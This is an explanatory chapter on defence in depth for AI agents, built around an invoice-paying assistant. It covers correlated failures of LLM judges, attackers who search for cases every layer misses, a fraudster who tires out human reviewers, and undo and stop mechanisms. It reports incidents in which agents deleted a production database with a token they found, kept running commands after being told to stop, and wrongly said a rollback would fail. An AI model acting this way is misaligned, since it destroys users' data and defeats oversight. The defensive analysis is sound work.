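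One of the team's test cases was a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. If an open valve adds up to 2 litres a second and has to stay open for at least three seconds, the shield for a 100-litre tank keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 94 litres. In the team's simulations, shielded learners followed the safety rules even during training, and some learned faster than unshielded ones because they lost no attempts to safety violations. The guarantee covers only the simplified model of the environment used to compute the shield. The calculation also has to account for every state in that model, which is easy for a water tank but infeasible for an email inbox because it has too many possible states.

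### What the invoice assistant can have checked

Proof checkers need a precise specification. Fallback controllers need a known safe state and an environment predictable enough that designers can tell whether the system can still reach that state. The invoice assistant meets these conditions for part of its job.

A certifying algorithm is well suited to matching an invoice to an order. Finding the right order for a badly written email may require a large model, but the model can identify the order and mark where each figure appears in the invoice. Ordinary software then checks that the supplier, items and prices agree, and that €700 plus 20% tax makes €840. If the model picked the wrong order, these checks will usually fail.

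| Question about the invoice | What software can check |
|---|---|
| Do the lines and the tax add up to the total? | Everything, by repeating the calculation |
| Does it match an order from this supplier? | Everything, if the order is on file and the model names it |
| Did the goods arrive? | Only whether somebody recorded a delivery |
| Is the payment wise? | Nothing, until someone says what "wise" means |

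The company can replace the last question with narrower ones, such as whether the price is more than 10% above the previous order's. Software can check this, but it would flag a fair increase in the price of paper and approve an order for brochures that nobody needs.

The assistant also has a natural fallback in holding the payment and passing the invoice to a clerk. The monitor must do this before any money leaves, because a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. An agent halfway through reorganising a customer database has no obvious safe state to fall back to, because stopping may leave some records in the old form and others in the new.

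Even holding an invoice is safe only for a time. Suppose the checks refer 100 of the 1,000 daily emails to clerks, who can handle 60 a day. The backlog grows by 40 a day and reaches 1,800 after 45 days. A newly referred invoice then waits 30 days, and if payment is due within 30 days, the company starts paying late.

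## Layers of safeguards and whether they fail together

Software can check an invoice's arithmetic and match it to an order, but nobody can write a rule that decides whether the payment is wise. A company can instead stack several imperfect checks, so that a bad payment goes out only if all of them miss it. It might keep the fixed rules on accounts and amounts and add a second model that judges each proposal. The second model is useful only if it catches bad proposals that the rules miss, which cannot be determined from its accuracy alone.

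### The arithmetic of layers

The joint miss rate is the share of harmful cases that every layer fails to stop. For two layers, it equals the first layer's miss rate, p₁, times the second layer's miss rate on the cases the first missed. If the layers fail independently, the second layer's miss rate on those cases is the same as its miss rate on all harmful cases, p₂, so the joint miss rate is p₁p₂. Two independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases therefore miss 1% together, and each further independent layer with the same miss rate divides the joint rate by ten.

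Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the appeal of layering safeguards with ten independent techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times. But if they all fail in exactly the same cases, the joint failure rate stays at one in ten and nine of the techniques add no protection.

Most stacks lie between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint miss rate for two layers that see the same input:

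p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases, which is possible only when their miss rates are equal. It is negative if each layer tends to catch what the other misses. For two layers that each miss 10%, the square root is 0.09, which gives these results:

| φ | Joint miss rate | Share of the first layer's misses that the second stops |
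|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | none |

Even a weak correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the joint miss rate compared with independent layers, although the second layer is still worth having. The formula also shows that the more accurate layer is not always the better one to add. Suppose the company already has a layer that misses 10%. Adding a second layer that also misses 10%, with φ = 0.5, lowers the joint rate to 5.5%, while adding an independent layer that misses 30% lowers it to 3%.

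False alarms accumulate as layers are added, because any one layer can stop an honest invoice. If five layers each wrongly stop 2% of honest invoices, and do so independently, together they stop 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If nearly all of the invoice assistant's 1,000 daily emails are honest, the layers will refer about 96 of them a day to clerks who can handle only 60. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a stack of seven safeguards had a false-refusal rate of 83%, where measurements of the individual layers had suggested 60%.

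### Common causes

The psychologist James Reason pictured protections as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. The picture does not explain why they would line up, so a reader may assume it happens only by chance. But several layers can also fail for one shared reason, and safety engineers spend much of their effort on these common-cause failures.

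A single accident can disable several safeguards. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, describe how a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two others ineffective, and only a low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Multiplying the four mechanisms' failure rates in normal use would have given a very misleading estimate of the danger.

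Engineers summarise such dependence with the beta factor, β. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, describes it as the conditional probability that a common cause also takes out the other channels. In the simplest model, a component fails with probability p, and a share β of its failures comes from causes that disable its backup too. Both then fail with probability

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

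Suppose two cooling pumps each fail to start one time in a thousand. If they fail independently, both fail one time in a million. If 5% of the failures have a common cause, such as a faulty batch of valves, both fail about one time in 20,000, and the common cause accounts for nearly all of these double failures. Making each pump ten times as reliable would improve the pair only about tenfold, instead of a hundredfold, and a third pump with valves from the same batch would barely help.

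For this reason the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose definition Ee and colleagues quote, asks for layers that are "independent and redundant", with safety functions that are diverse as well as duplicated. A plant can use pumps of different designs, with separate power supplies, in separate rooms. Each difference removes a known cause of the pumps failing together, but engineers cannot do this for causes nobody has thought of. Software also offers fewer physical differences to work with.

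### Programs written apart that fail together

In the 1970s and 1980s, software engineers hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, the versions would fail independently. The computer would run all the versions and take a majority vote. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of the independence assumption.

In one experiment, 27 versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers at two universities had each written one version from the same specification, without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

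Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so programmers who never meet still make mistakes in the same places. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the result as a covariance. Applied to two safeguards, let a(x) and b(x) be the probabilities that each misses case x. If the safeguards do not influence each other, the joint miss rate is the average of a(x)b(x) over all cases, and

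average of ab = (average of a)(average of b) + Cov(a, b).

The covariance is positive whenever the same cases tend to be hard for both safeguards. Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmful emails are easy, and each safeguard misses 1% of them. The other 100 are hard, and each safeguard misses half. Each then misses 59 emails on average. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same three or four emails, but in this example both miss about 25, nearly all of them hard. This overlap comes from the difficulty of the emails, not from copying between the teams that built the safeguards, so separating the teams would not reduce it.

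Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that the covariance can also be negative if the methods differ enough. For example, one safeguard might fail more often on scanned invoices and another on long ones, so both would fail on the same invoice less often than if their failures were independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the programmers. They used the same specification and made 69 attempts by combining five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the 200 test cases. At least two versions failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115.

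Many versions made the same geometric mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points. Translating the task into another language did not remove the mistake. Of the 146 pairs of failing versions in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

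Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, when Ron and colleagues tried every group of three versions. However, more than half of the single-version failures came from one very poor program, which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because a majority vote adopts any mistake that two of the three versions share. A stack of safeguards tolerates shared mistakes better, because any one layer can block the action.

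### Rules and model judges for agent actions

Yang applied the same question to checks on an agent's proposed actions. The study used 1,119 actions, such as commands that could delete a database or publish a password, and 560 of them were labelled as actions that should be blocked. One layer was a set of 174 fixed text patterns. The other four were general-purpose models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Each judge read the action and answered allow, warn, block or review, where review means referring the action to a person.

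| Pair of layers | Missed alone | Missed together if independent | Missed together, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus and Claude Haiku | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Fixed patterns and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Haiku and Opus, the two judges in the first row, each missed 59 dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, Opus would have missed about six of the 59 that Haiku missed. It missed 29, almost half, which corresponds to a φ of 0.43. The fixed patterns missed 7 of the 59 actions that Opus missed, about the same proportion as they missed overall. Although the patterns were less accurate than Haiku, pairing them with Opus left about a quarter as many dangerous actions unstopped as pairing Haiku with Opus.

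Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent layers. Let P be the measured joint miss rate and g the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which is √(p₁p₂) for two layers. A stack of n independent layers that each miss a share g would miss gⁿ together. Setting gⁿ equal to P gives

n = ln P / ln g.

For the two judges, this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. For the patterns and Opus, it is about 2.1, which is above 2 because they missed slightly fewer actions together than expected if their misses were independent.

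These figures count a referral to a person as a catch. The next table counts only blocks.

| Stack | Actual layers | Equivalent layers | Joint misses out of 560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 2 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 27 to 53 |
| All four judges | 4 | 1.65 | 19 |
| Fixed patterns and one judge | 2 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 7 to 14 |
| Fixed patterns and all four judges | 5 | 2.77 | 2 |

The OpenAI judge answered "review" for 47 of the dangerous actions, so its miss rate depends on whether those referrals count as catches. The rate is 1.4% if someone competent handles every referral and 9.8% if nobody does. Five of the study's conclusions changed with this choice, and counting referrals as catches favoured the OpenAI judge in all five.

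The study also measured how many dangerous actions each extra layer caught that a stack of three judges had let through. Summed over the four possible sets of three judges, the fixed patterns caught 86 on the strict count, while a fourth judge caught 22. An extra set of patterns for cloud services reduced the pattern layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught no additional actions for the stack, because the judges already caught nearly everything it found. A buyer who compared safeguards by their separate scores would have chosen the cloud patterns over a crude blocklist that missed 85.7% of dangerous actions, but the blocklist caught nine that the stack had missed.

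When two layers have different miss rates, the number of equivalent layers exceeds 1 even if one layer catches nothing that the other misses. For the blocklist and a judge, this minimum is 1.83 to 1.88, so a score of 1.9 is almost no evidence of independence. The number also doesn't measure how good the layers are. The standard patterns missed 52.9% of a set of cloud and identity cases they were not written for, and a layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two are fully independent.

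The good result for fixed patterns is also less general than it looks. Yang built the pattern layer, tuned it on one of the three sets of actions, and added rules when another set revealed gaps. The tests detected no correlation between patterns and judges in 560 cases, but this does not establish that they are independent. On 558 risky programs collected by another team, every layer missed most cases, and the combinations of patterns and judges performed only about midway between what complete overlap and independence would give. All the actions were also written or generated in advance, and nobody revised them to get past the layers. The contrast between the two types of pair is still good evidence, because it reappeared when the judges' answers were collected again with fixed model versions.

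### Many judges, few independent votes

Adding a judge from a different vendor did not fix the overlap in Yang's test. The new judge, from DeepSeek, formed 1.26 to 1.34 equivalent layers with each of the other four on the strict count, no better than two judges from the same vendor.

Studies of model judges in other tasks suggest the same conclusion. They usually estimate how many independent votes a panel of n judges is worth, using n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. This estimate measures the evidence in a vote, which differs from the number of equivalent layers. The panels judged things like product data and answer quality, so their figures are only indirect evidence about security checks.

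| Study | Judges | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 2.18 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 | about 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | 3.51 |

Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 among the nine judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At that correlation, the formula never gives more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6 independent votes, however many similar judges the company adds.

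In *SynthAVE*, models' errors were less correlated across families (0.34) than within a family (0.53), so choosing different families helps somewhat. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, models that differed in family, prompt style or training seed still shared some errors. Ghanem also cites a 2025 finding by Goel and colleagues that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so the problem may grow.

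The cause of the overlap is harder to establish than its size. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. They attacked each safeguard with a search program adapted to it and recorded which of 100 harmful requests succeeded. Yang cites an earlier version of their study, which reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.75. These correlations might suggest that the safeguards share weaknesses.

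In the revised version, the researchers added a control by running the same attack several times on the model with no safeguard. The results of separate runs had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation. Some requests get past the model more easily than others. Adjusting statistically for this removed 71% of the correlation among the six safeguards other than the guard model (a separate model that classifies requests and answers). The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any particular pair of safeguards shares a flaw, but it does not show that they are independent. Yang could not settle the question for agent actions, where difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how the study estimated it.

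The company loses the same amount whatever makes every judge miss a fraudulent payment, but the cause affects the remedy. If the judges fail together because one vendor's training has a gap, another vendor's model may catch the frauds they miss. If some frauds look like ordinary business to any judge that sees only the text, the company needs a check that uses other information.

### An attacker who chooses the cases

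A joint miss rate is the share of test cases that every layer misses. It predicts losses reasonably well when future cases resemble the test cases, as the assistant's unintentional mistakes may. But an attacker has no reason to send typical cases and will look for ones that get past every layer.

Suppose two stacks of safeguards each miss one test case in 1,000. The first stack's misses are scattered, and small changes to a missed case usually get it caught. The second stack misses every invoice with one particular feature, which is rare in the tests. The stacks work equally well against random errors, but once an attacker discovers the feature, the second gives no protection until the company repairs it. The average miss rate is therefore not an upper limit on how often an attacker can succeed.

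Attacking each layer separately does not supply that limit either. Combining the separate results could overstate the danger, because a case that gets past one safeguard may fail at the next. It could also understate the danger, because an attacker who knows the whole stack can look for a case that gets past all the layers at once. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's comparisons that were precise enough to tell, estimates built from single layers were lower than the attack success measured against the assembled stack. The strength of a layer also depended on the attack method. Against their guard model, 3% of attacks succeeded under one method and 19% under another that used a thirtieth of the search budget.

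A fixed rule can avoid this problem for the cases it covers. Because the monitor refuses every unknown account, an attacker cannot find one that it misses, and nine extra model judges would add nothing. Judges are useful for promises that no rule can express, such as paying only genuine invoices. They can lengthen an attacker's search and produce more failed attempts for someone to notice, but the company should not multiply their miss rates to estimate its fraud risk.

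### Shared weaknesses of alignment techniques

The same question arises for methods that try to make the model itself safe. OpenAI names defence in depth as a core principle of its safety work, and Google DeepMind appeals to it for the risk of misuse. Dung and Mai argue that its value depends on whether alignment techniques, which aim to keep an AI system from causing harm, fail under the same conditions. They examined seven:

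- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses ratings from another model, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation has a weaker supervisor train a more capable model.
- Debate has two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
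- Iterated amplification has a person divide hard tasks among weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the combined work.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

They then judged which techniques each of seven conditions could defeat.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | iterated amplification, Scientist AI; debate unclear |
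| Abilities grow very great or jump suddenly | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| The model pretends early in training to share its developers' aims | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
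| Judging an answer is no easier than producing it | human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | all except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the three cheapest techniques to add to present models, and they share five of the seven weaknesses. A developer that uses all three has more layers, but probably little more protection if a model learns to pretend. Dung and Mai favour research on combining debate with representation engineering, because together they cover every condition in the table except the last and possibly cost. Nobody has shown that the combination works in a leading model.

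The table records two researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they call the analysis exploratory. It lists iterated amplification as free of the problems of pretence and collusion, but their discussion says the technique may be prone to both. A shared failure condition also doesn't determine how strongly two techniques' failures are correlated, since both might be vulnerable to a deceptive model and still fail on different models. The argument does establish that a developer who multiplies the failure rates of several training methods has to supply evidence that they fail independently. Methods that adjust the same network through similar training have an obvious way to fail together.

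### What would make layers different

Ghanem lists six things that AI systems can share when they build, defend and test the same software. The table applies the list to two safeguards on the invoice assistant.

| What the safeguards share | How they could fail together | A layer that differs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learned the same idea of a normal invoice | A list of approved accounts |
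| Ancestry of the model | Text that deceives one also deceives its relative | A model with another base |
| Training method and vendor | Both favour the same style of writing | Another vendor's model |
| Tools and prompts | The same faulty software feeds both | Separate software |
| Method of checking | Both estimate what is likely | A calculation or a proof |
| Standard of comparison | Both rely on the same wrong record | A fact from another source |

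Changing the vendor addresses the third row and part of the second. The models may still have learned from much the same public text, which is consistent with the small gains in the measurements. Fixed rules differ from a model in more rows, but they can share a dependency with each other. For example, the company's checks on account numbers and orders both rely on the supplier records. If a clerk enters a fraudster's details there, both checks pass, just as one falling aircraft disabled several mechanisms on the bomb. Calling a number from an old contract would not depend on the altered record.

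The company can test for dependence directly. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses flaws produced by a particular system with how often it misses flaws from an independent source. Suppose a judge misses 30% of the assistant's own bad proposals but only 10% of equally bad ones written by auditors. The judge is then three times as likely to miss a bad proposal when it comes from the assistant it supervises. A test that used only the auditors' examples would not reveal this weakness.

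Yang recommends choosing layers that work by different mechanisms and then measuring the assembled stack. A better stack takes more cases to measure. Two of the 560 dangerous actions in the study got past all five layers, which is consistent with a true joint miss rate of about 0.04% to 1.3%. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 harmful cases with no joint misses, and the result would hold only for cases of that kind.

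The measurement can also go out of date when the model changes. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a separate collection. In the same study, the service answered 50 of 112 batches meant for Claude Opus 5 with an older version, and in 36 of those the switch was visible only in the recorded model name. A company that buys its judges as an online service should log which model answered each request and repeat the joint test when that model changes.

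## Human approval, detection and recovery

When automatic checks leave a proposal undecided, the invoice company sends it to a clerk, who then becomes part of the protection. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability, people should apply protection correctly by habit, and the protection should match their own picture of what needs protecting, because they make mistakes when they have to translate between the two. Approval prompts for agents often fail on both counts, because users come to click "approve" automatically and the prompts show them something they find hard to judge.

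### The parts of an approval step

Whoever designs an approval step has to decide which actions trigger it, what the approver sees, how long the approver has to respond, and what happens if nobody does.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one way to decide which actions need review. Actions that only read files go ahead at once, as do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review those edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions. Another model reviews shell commands, web requests and most other actions. The invoice company could likewise let the assistant look up suppliers freely and have a clerk review only the payments that the company's fixed rules cannot settle.

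The weakest part of human approval is often the information shown to the person. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial use show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the facts needed to judge an action may lie outside the action.

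An approval request that contains only "Pay €840 to the printing firm?" has the same fault. The clerk needs to see the order, the account on record and the date that account was last changed. The software should fetch these from the company's databases, as the monitor does. Anthropic's reviewing model does not see the agent's messages, so the agent cannot use them to talk it into a bad decision. The payment system must carry out exactly the proposal the clerk saw, which it can check by comparing hashes.

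If nobody answers the approval request, the fail-safe default is to pay nothing. Claude Code ends the process when it reaches its limit on blocked actions and no person is available. An invoice can stay pending for longer, so the company needs an alarm before the payment is due.

### What people do with prompts

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's first post on auto mode, and 97% according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates do not prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. A clerk who made no mistakes would still approve 96% of cases if 2 out of 50 were fraudulent.

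A better test is to plant a dangerous action and see whether the reviewer stops it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one approval prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier, the model that reviews actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

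Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so careful people working on their own systems may do much better. Part of the decline may also come from testers who click quickly and so see more prompts. Still, the result is bad enough that an untested human check can't be assumed to be reliable. The testers would also have added little to the classifier, since they stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed.

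*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the actions went through automatically, typically because users had switched the prompts off, and in 31 the prompts did not explain the effects. The problem predates agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research from 2010 and 2012 which found that people accepted consent dialogs because they looked familiar, and that few users read or understood the permissions apps requested. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites evidence that people pay less attention to security warnings when they are repeated.

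The obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but this approach works only if the sandbox is secure. Another option is to ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans because the engineering is bad rather than because the plans are dangerous, but they are evidently reading them.

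### How many cases one clerk can review

If the checks escalate 5% of the assistant's 1,000 daily emails and each escalated email takes three minutes to review, the clerk will spend 2.5 hours a day reviewing 50 of them.

A more cautious threshold catches more harm but stops more legitimate invoices. In Anthropic's March figures for auto mode, the classifier's fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding a slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At the same rates, and with almost entirely legitimate email, using the first stage alone would send the clerk about 85 legitimate emails a day, more than four hours' work. Using both stages would send about four, or twelve minutes' work. Anthropic had only 52 real harmful actions to test on, so the miss rates are rough.

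These figures leave out the clerk's own mistakes. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who catches everything up to a capacity of C cases and then tires. At case number ℓ, the chance of catching a harmful action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Each case beyond the capacity therefore lowers the chance by two percentage points, until the chance reaches 20%. The table applies this formula to a clerk with a capacity of 50 who hurries instead of letting a backlog build up. The second column has invented figures for the company's checks, and the calculation assumes that harmful emails arrive evenly through the day.

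| Emails escalated | Harmful emails that reach the clerk | Review time at three minutes each | Harmful emails missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 1 hour | 30% |
| 50 | 85% | 2.5 hours | 15% |
| 100 | 95% | 5 hours | 28% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50 hours | 74% |

Going from 50 cases to 100 nearly doubles the missed harm, because the tired clerk lets through more than the stricter checks add.

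Turan found the same pattern in a simulation with 125 actions by programming agents. With a capacity of 50, the best policy escalated 72% of actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 39% through. Turan acknowledges that the pattern follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, which was not fitted to real reviewers. The model also optimistically assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect.

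An attacker can exploit a reviewer's fatigue. Turan simulated an attacker who hides a malicious action behind harmless ones that also trigger review. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 and the policy escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attacker a 40% chance of success. When the policy escalated only 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before the chance rose above zero. Anyone can email the invoice assistant, so a fraudster could send dozens of odd but harmless invoices before the forged one. The company can make this harder by limiting how many cases from new senders reach the clerk each day and by putting the largest sums first in the queue.

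### The dispute over constant involvement

On 21 October 2026, officials from two US agencies differed on how closely people should supervise agents. MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news site, reports that Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection (CBP) told a Washington conference that a human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture (USDA), questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let the tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

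Phogat also stressed the need to keep personal and law enforcement data inside agency networks. This need supports his position, because an agency cannot take back leaked data, and a person may notice a problem that the rules don't cover.

The arithmetic supports Rojas on the narrower question of whether a person should approve every step. Reviewing all 1,000 of the invoice company's emails would take 50 hours a day, the work of more than six full-time clerks, and the evidence on prompts suggests that the clerks would soon stop reading carefully. But a report afterwards helps only if someone can still correct the mistake. The two positions are compatible if a person approves the irreversible steps and reads reports on the rest. This is close to the six agencies' advice to require human approval before high-impact actions.

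### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

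A model deleted a live database in nine seconds with a single command, which erased the volume holding the database and the backups that Railway kept there. The model had instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked, but nothing outside the model enforced them, and Railway's interface did not require confirmation. An approval prompt might not have helped, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits.

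Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, which is fast for a person but too slow to interrupt the deletion. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars for which the rental firms had no records. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday evening, Railway's chief executive recovered the data within an hour from internal emergency backups, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Αδιανόητο* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane confirming this.

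Railway disputes one point in Crane's account, that every Railway token had full powers. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Either way, a token Crane had created to manage web addresses could delete a database. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older interface the agent used did not. Railway has since added the delay there too.

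The case is mostly evidence for ordinary precautions that don't depend on a better model. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, and a delay before it took effect would have let Crane cancel it. A recent backup that he could restore himself would have spared his customers a weekend of disruption.

When asked for an explanation, the model listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it does not establish what caused the deletion. A model's advice on recovery also needs checking. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin and told him that a rollback would not work, as Fortune (2025) reports. He tried one anyway and got his data back, according to Vanlightly in *Remediation*.

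### Ways to undo an action

The safest arrangement is a staged commit, in which changes collect in a queue and take effect only when someone releases them. If the invoice company sends every payment at five o'clock, a clerk who spots a mistake at three can cancel the payment without losing any money.

Once a change has taken effect, software can restore an earlier state or apply a compensating action that offsets the change. *POLAR* (2026) describes agent systems based on the Saga pattern, a database method from 1987 that pairs each step with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs these actions in reverse order. It can release a reserved sum, but if it has sent a mistaken email, it can only send a correction. *POLAR* works out the recovery sequence before the agent acts, so a person can inspect it before giving approval.

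Restoring an earlier state has to cover both the agent and the systems it acts on. If the company cancels the day's queued payments and resets its payment database to that morning's copy, but the assistant's context still records an invoice as paid, the assistant may never pay it. If the company resets only the context, the assistant may propose the same payment again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together and keeps a record of the failed attempt, so the agent can try something else. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that although software can always cut back an agent's context, it can reverse only some changes to the outside world.

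*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms that undo outside effects, such as payments, were even rarer.

It is hard to tell from a tool's description which actions can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, their draft rating differed from the one implied by the tool's own labels, though some of these differences may be errors in the draft ratings. Their experiments showed that recovery depends on whether someone saved the earlier state and on what has changed since. The company should therefore practise restoring its data before it needs to.

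Backups belong in a separate account that no credential within an agent's reach can alter. The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it, so staff should search an agent's environment for forgotten credentials as well as checking the list of those issued to it.

### Stopping an agent in time

The company also needs a way to stop the assistant. At the October conference, Felipe Fernandez of the security firm Fortinet Federal said that employees responsible for an agent need a "kill switch". The switch has to work outside the model, because an agent may not obey an instruction to stop. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. The invoice company can revoke the assistant's credentials and set the payment queue to reject its requests.

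Saltzer and Schroeder described the difficulty of revoking access while somebody is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable, and cutting the user off may cause serious disruption. Staged commits make the choice easier, because a half-finished batch has no effect yet.

A stop can also be automatic. Claude Code falls back to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This catches an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions, but it would not catch a single harmful action that the classifier allows.

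A person can rarely react as fast as an agent acts. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 of a user's files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at an even pace, a user who stopped it after one minute would still have lost more than half. The company therefore needs either a monitor as fast as the agent or a delay before deletions become permanent that is longer than people take to notice them. Even Railway's 48-hour delay might be too short, since a deletion on Friday afternoon becomes permanent before staff return on Monday.

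No delay helps once data have leaked, because the recipient keeps a copy whatever the company restores.

| Harm | What the company can still do |
|---|---|
| A wrong payment is waiting in the queue | Cancel it |
| A file or record has gone | Restore it from a separate backup, but lose later changes |
| A payment has left the bank | Ask for it back, perhaps without success |
| A password has leaked | Replace it, and investigate what the thief did with it |
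| A supplier's bank details have leaked | Warn the supplier |

Saltzer and Schroeder discussed reliably recording a compromise as a possible substitute for preventing it. Their example was a tactical plan, which loses its value to the enemy if its owner learns of the theft and makes a new one. A stolen password also loses its value once its owner changes it, so fast detection protects it fairly well. A supplier cannot change its bank account as easily, and nobody can make customers' personal details secret again. The clerk's 2.5 hours are therefore better spent on payments about to leave and messages to outsiders than on changes that a backup can reverse.

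## Evidence in place of proof: testing, repair and the claim of secure design

The clerks' workload depends on how often the assistant goes wrong. Nobody can prove anything about that rate from the model itself, so the company has to estimate it from tests, which can support only modest claims.

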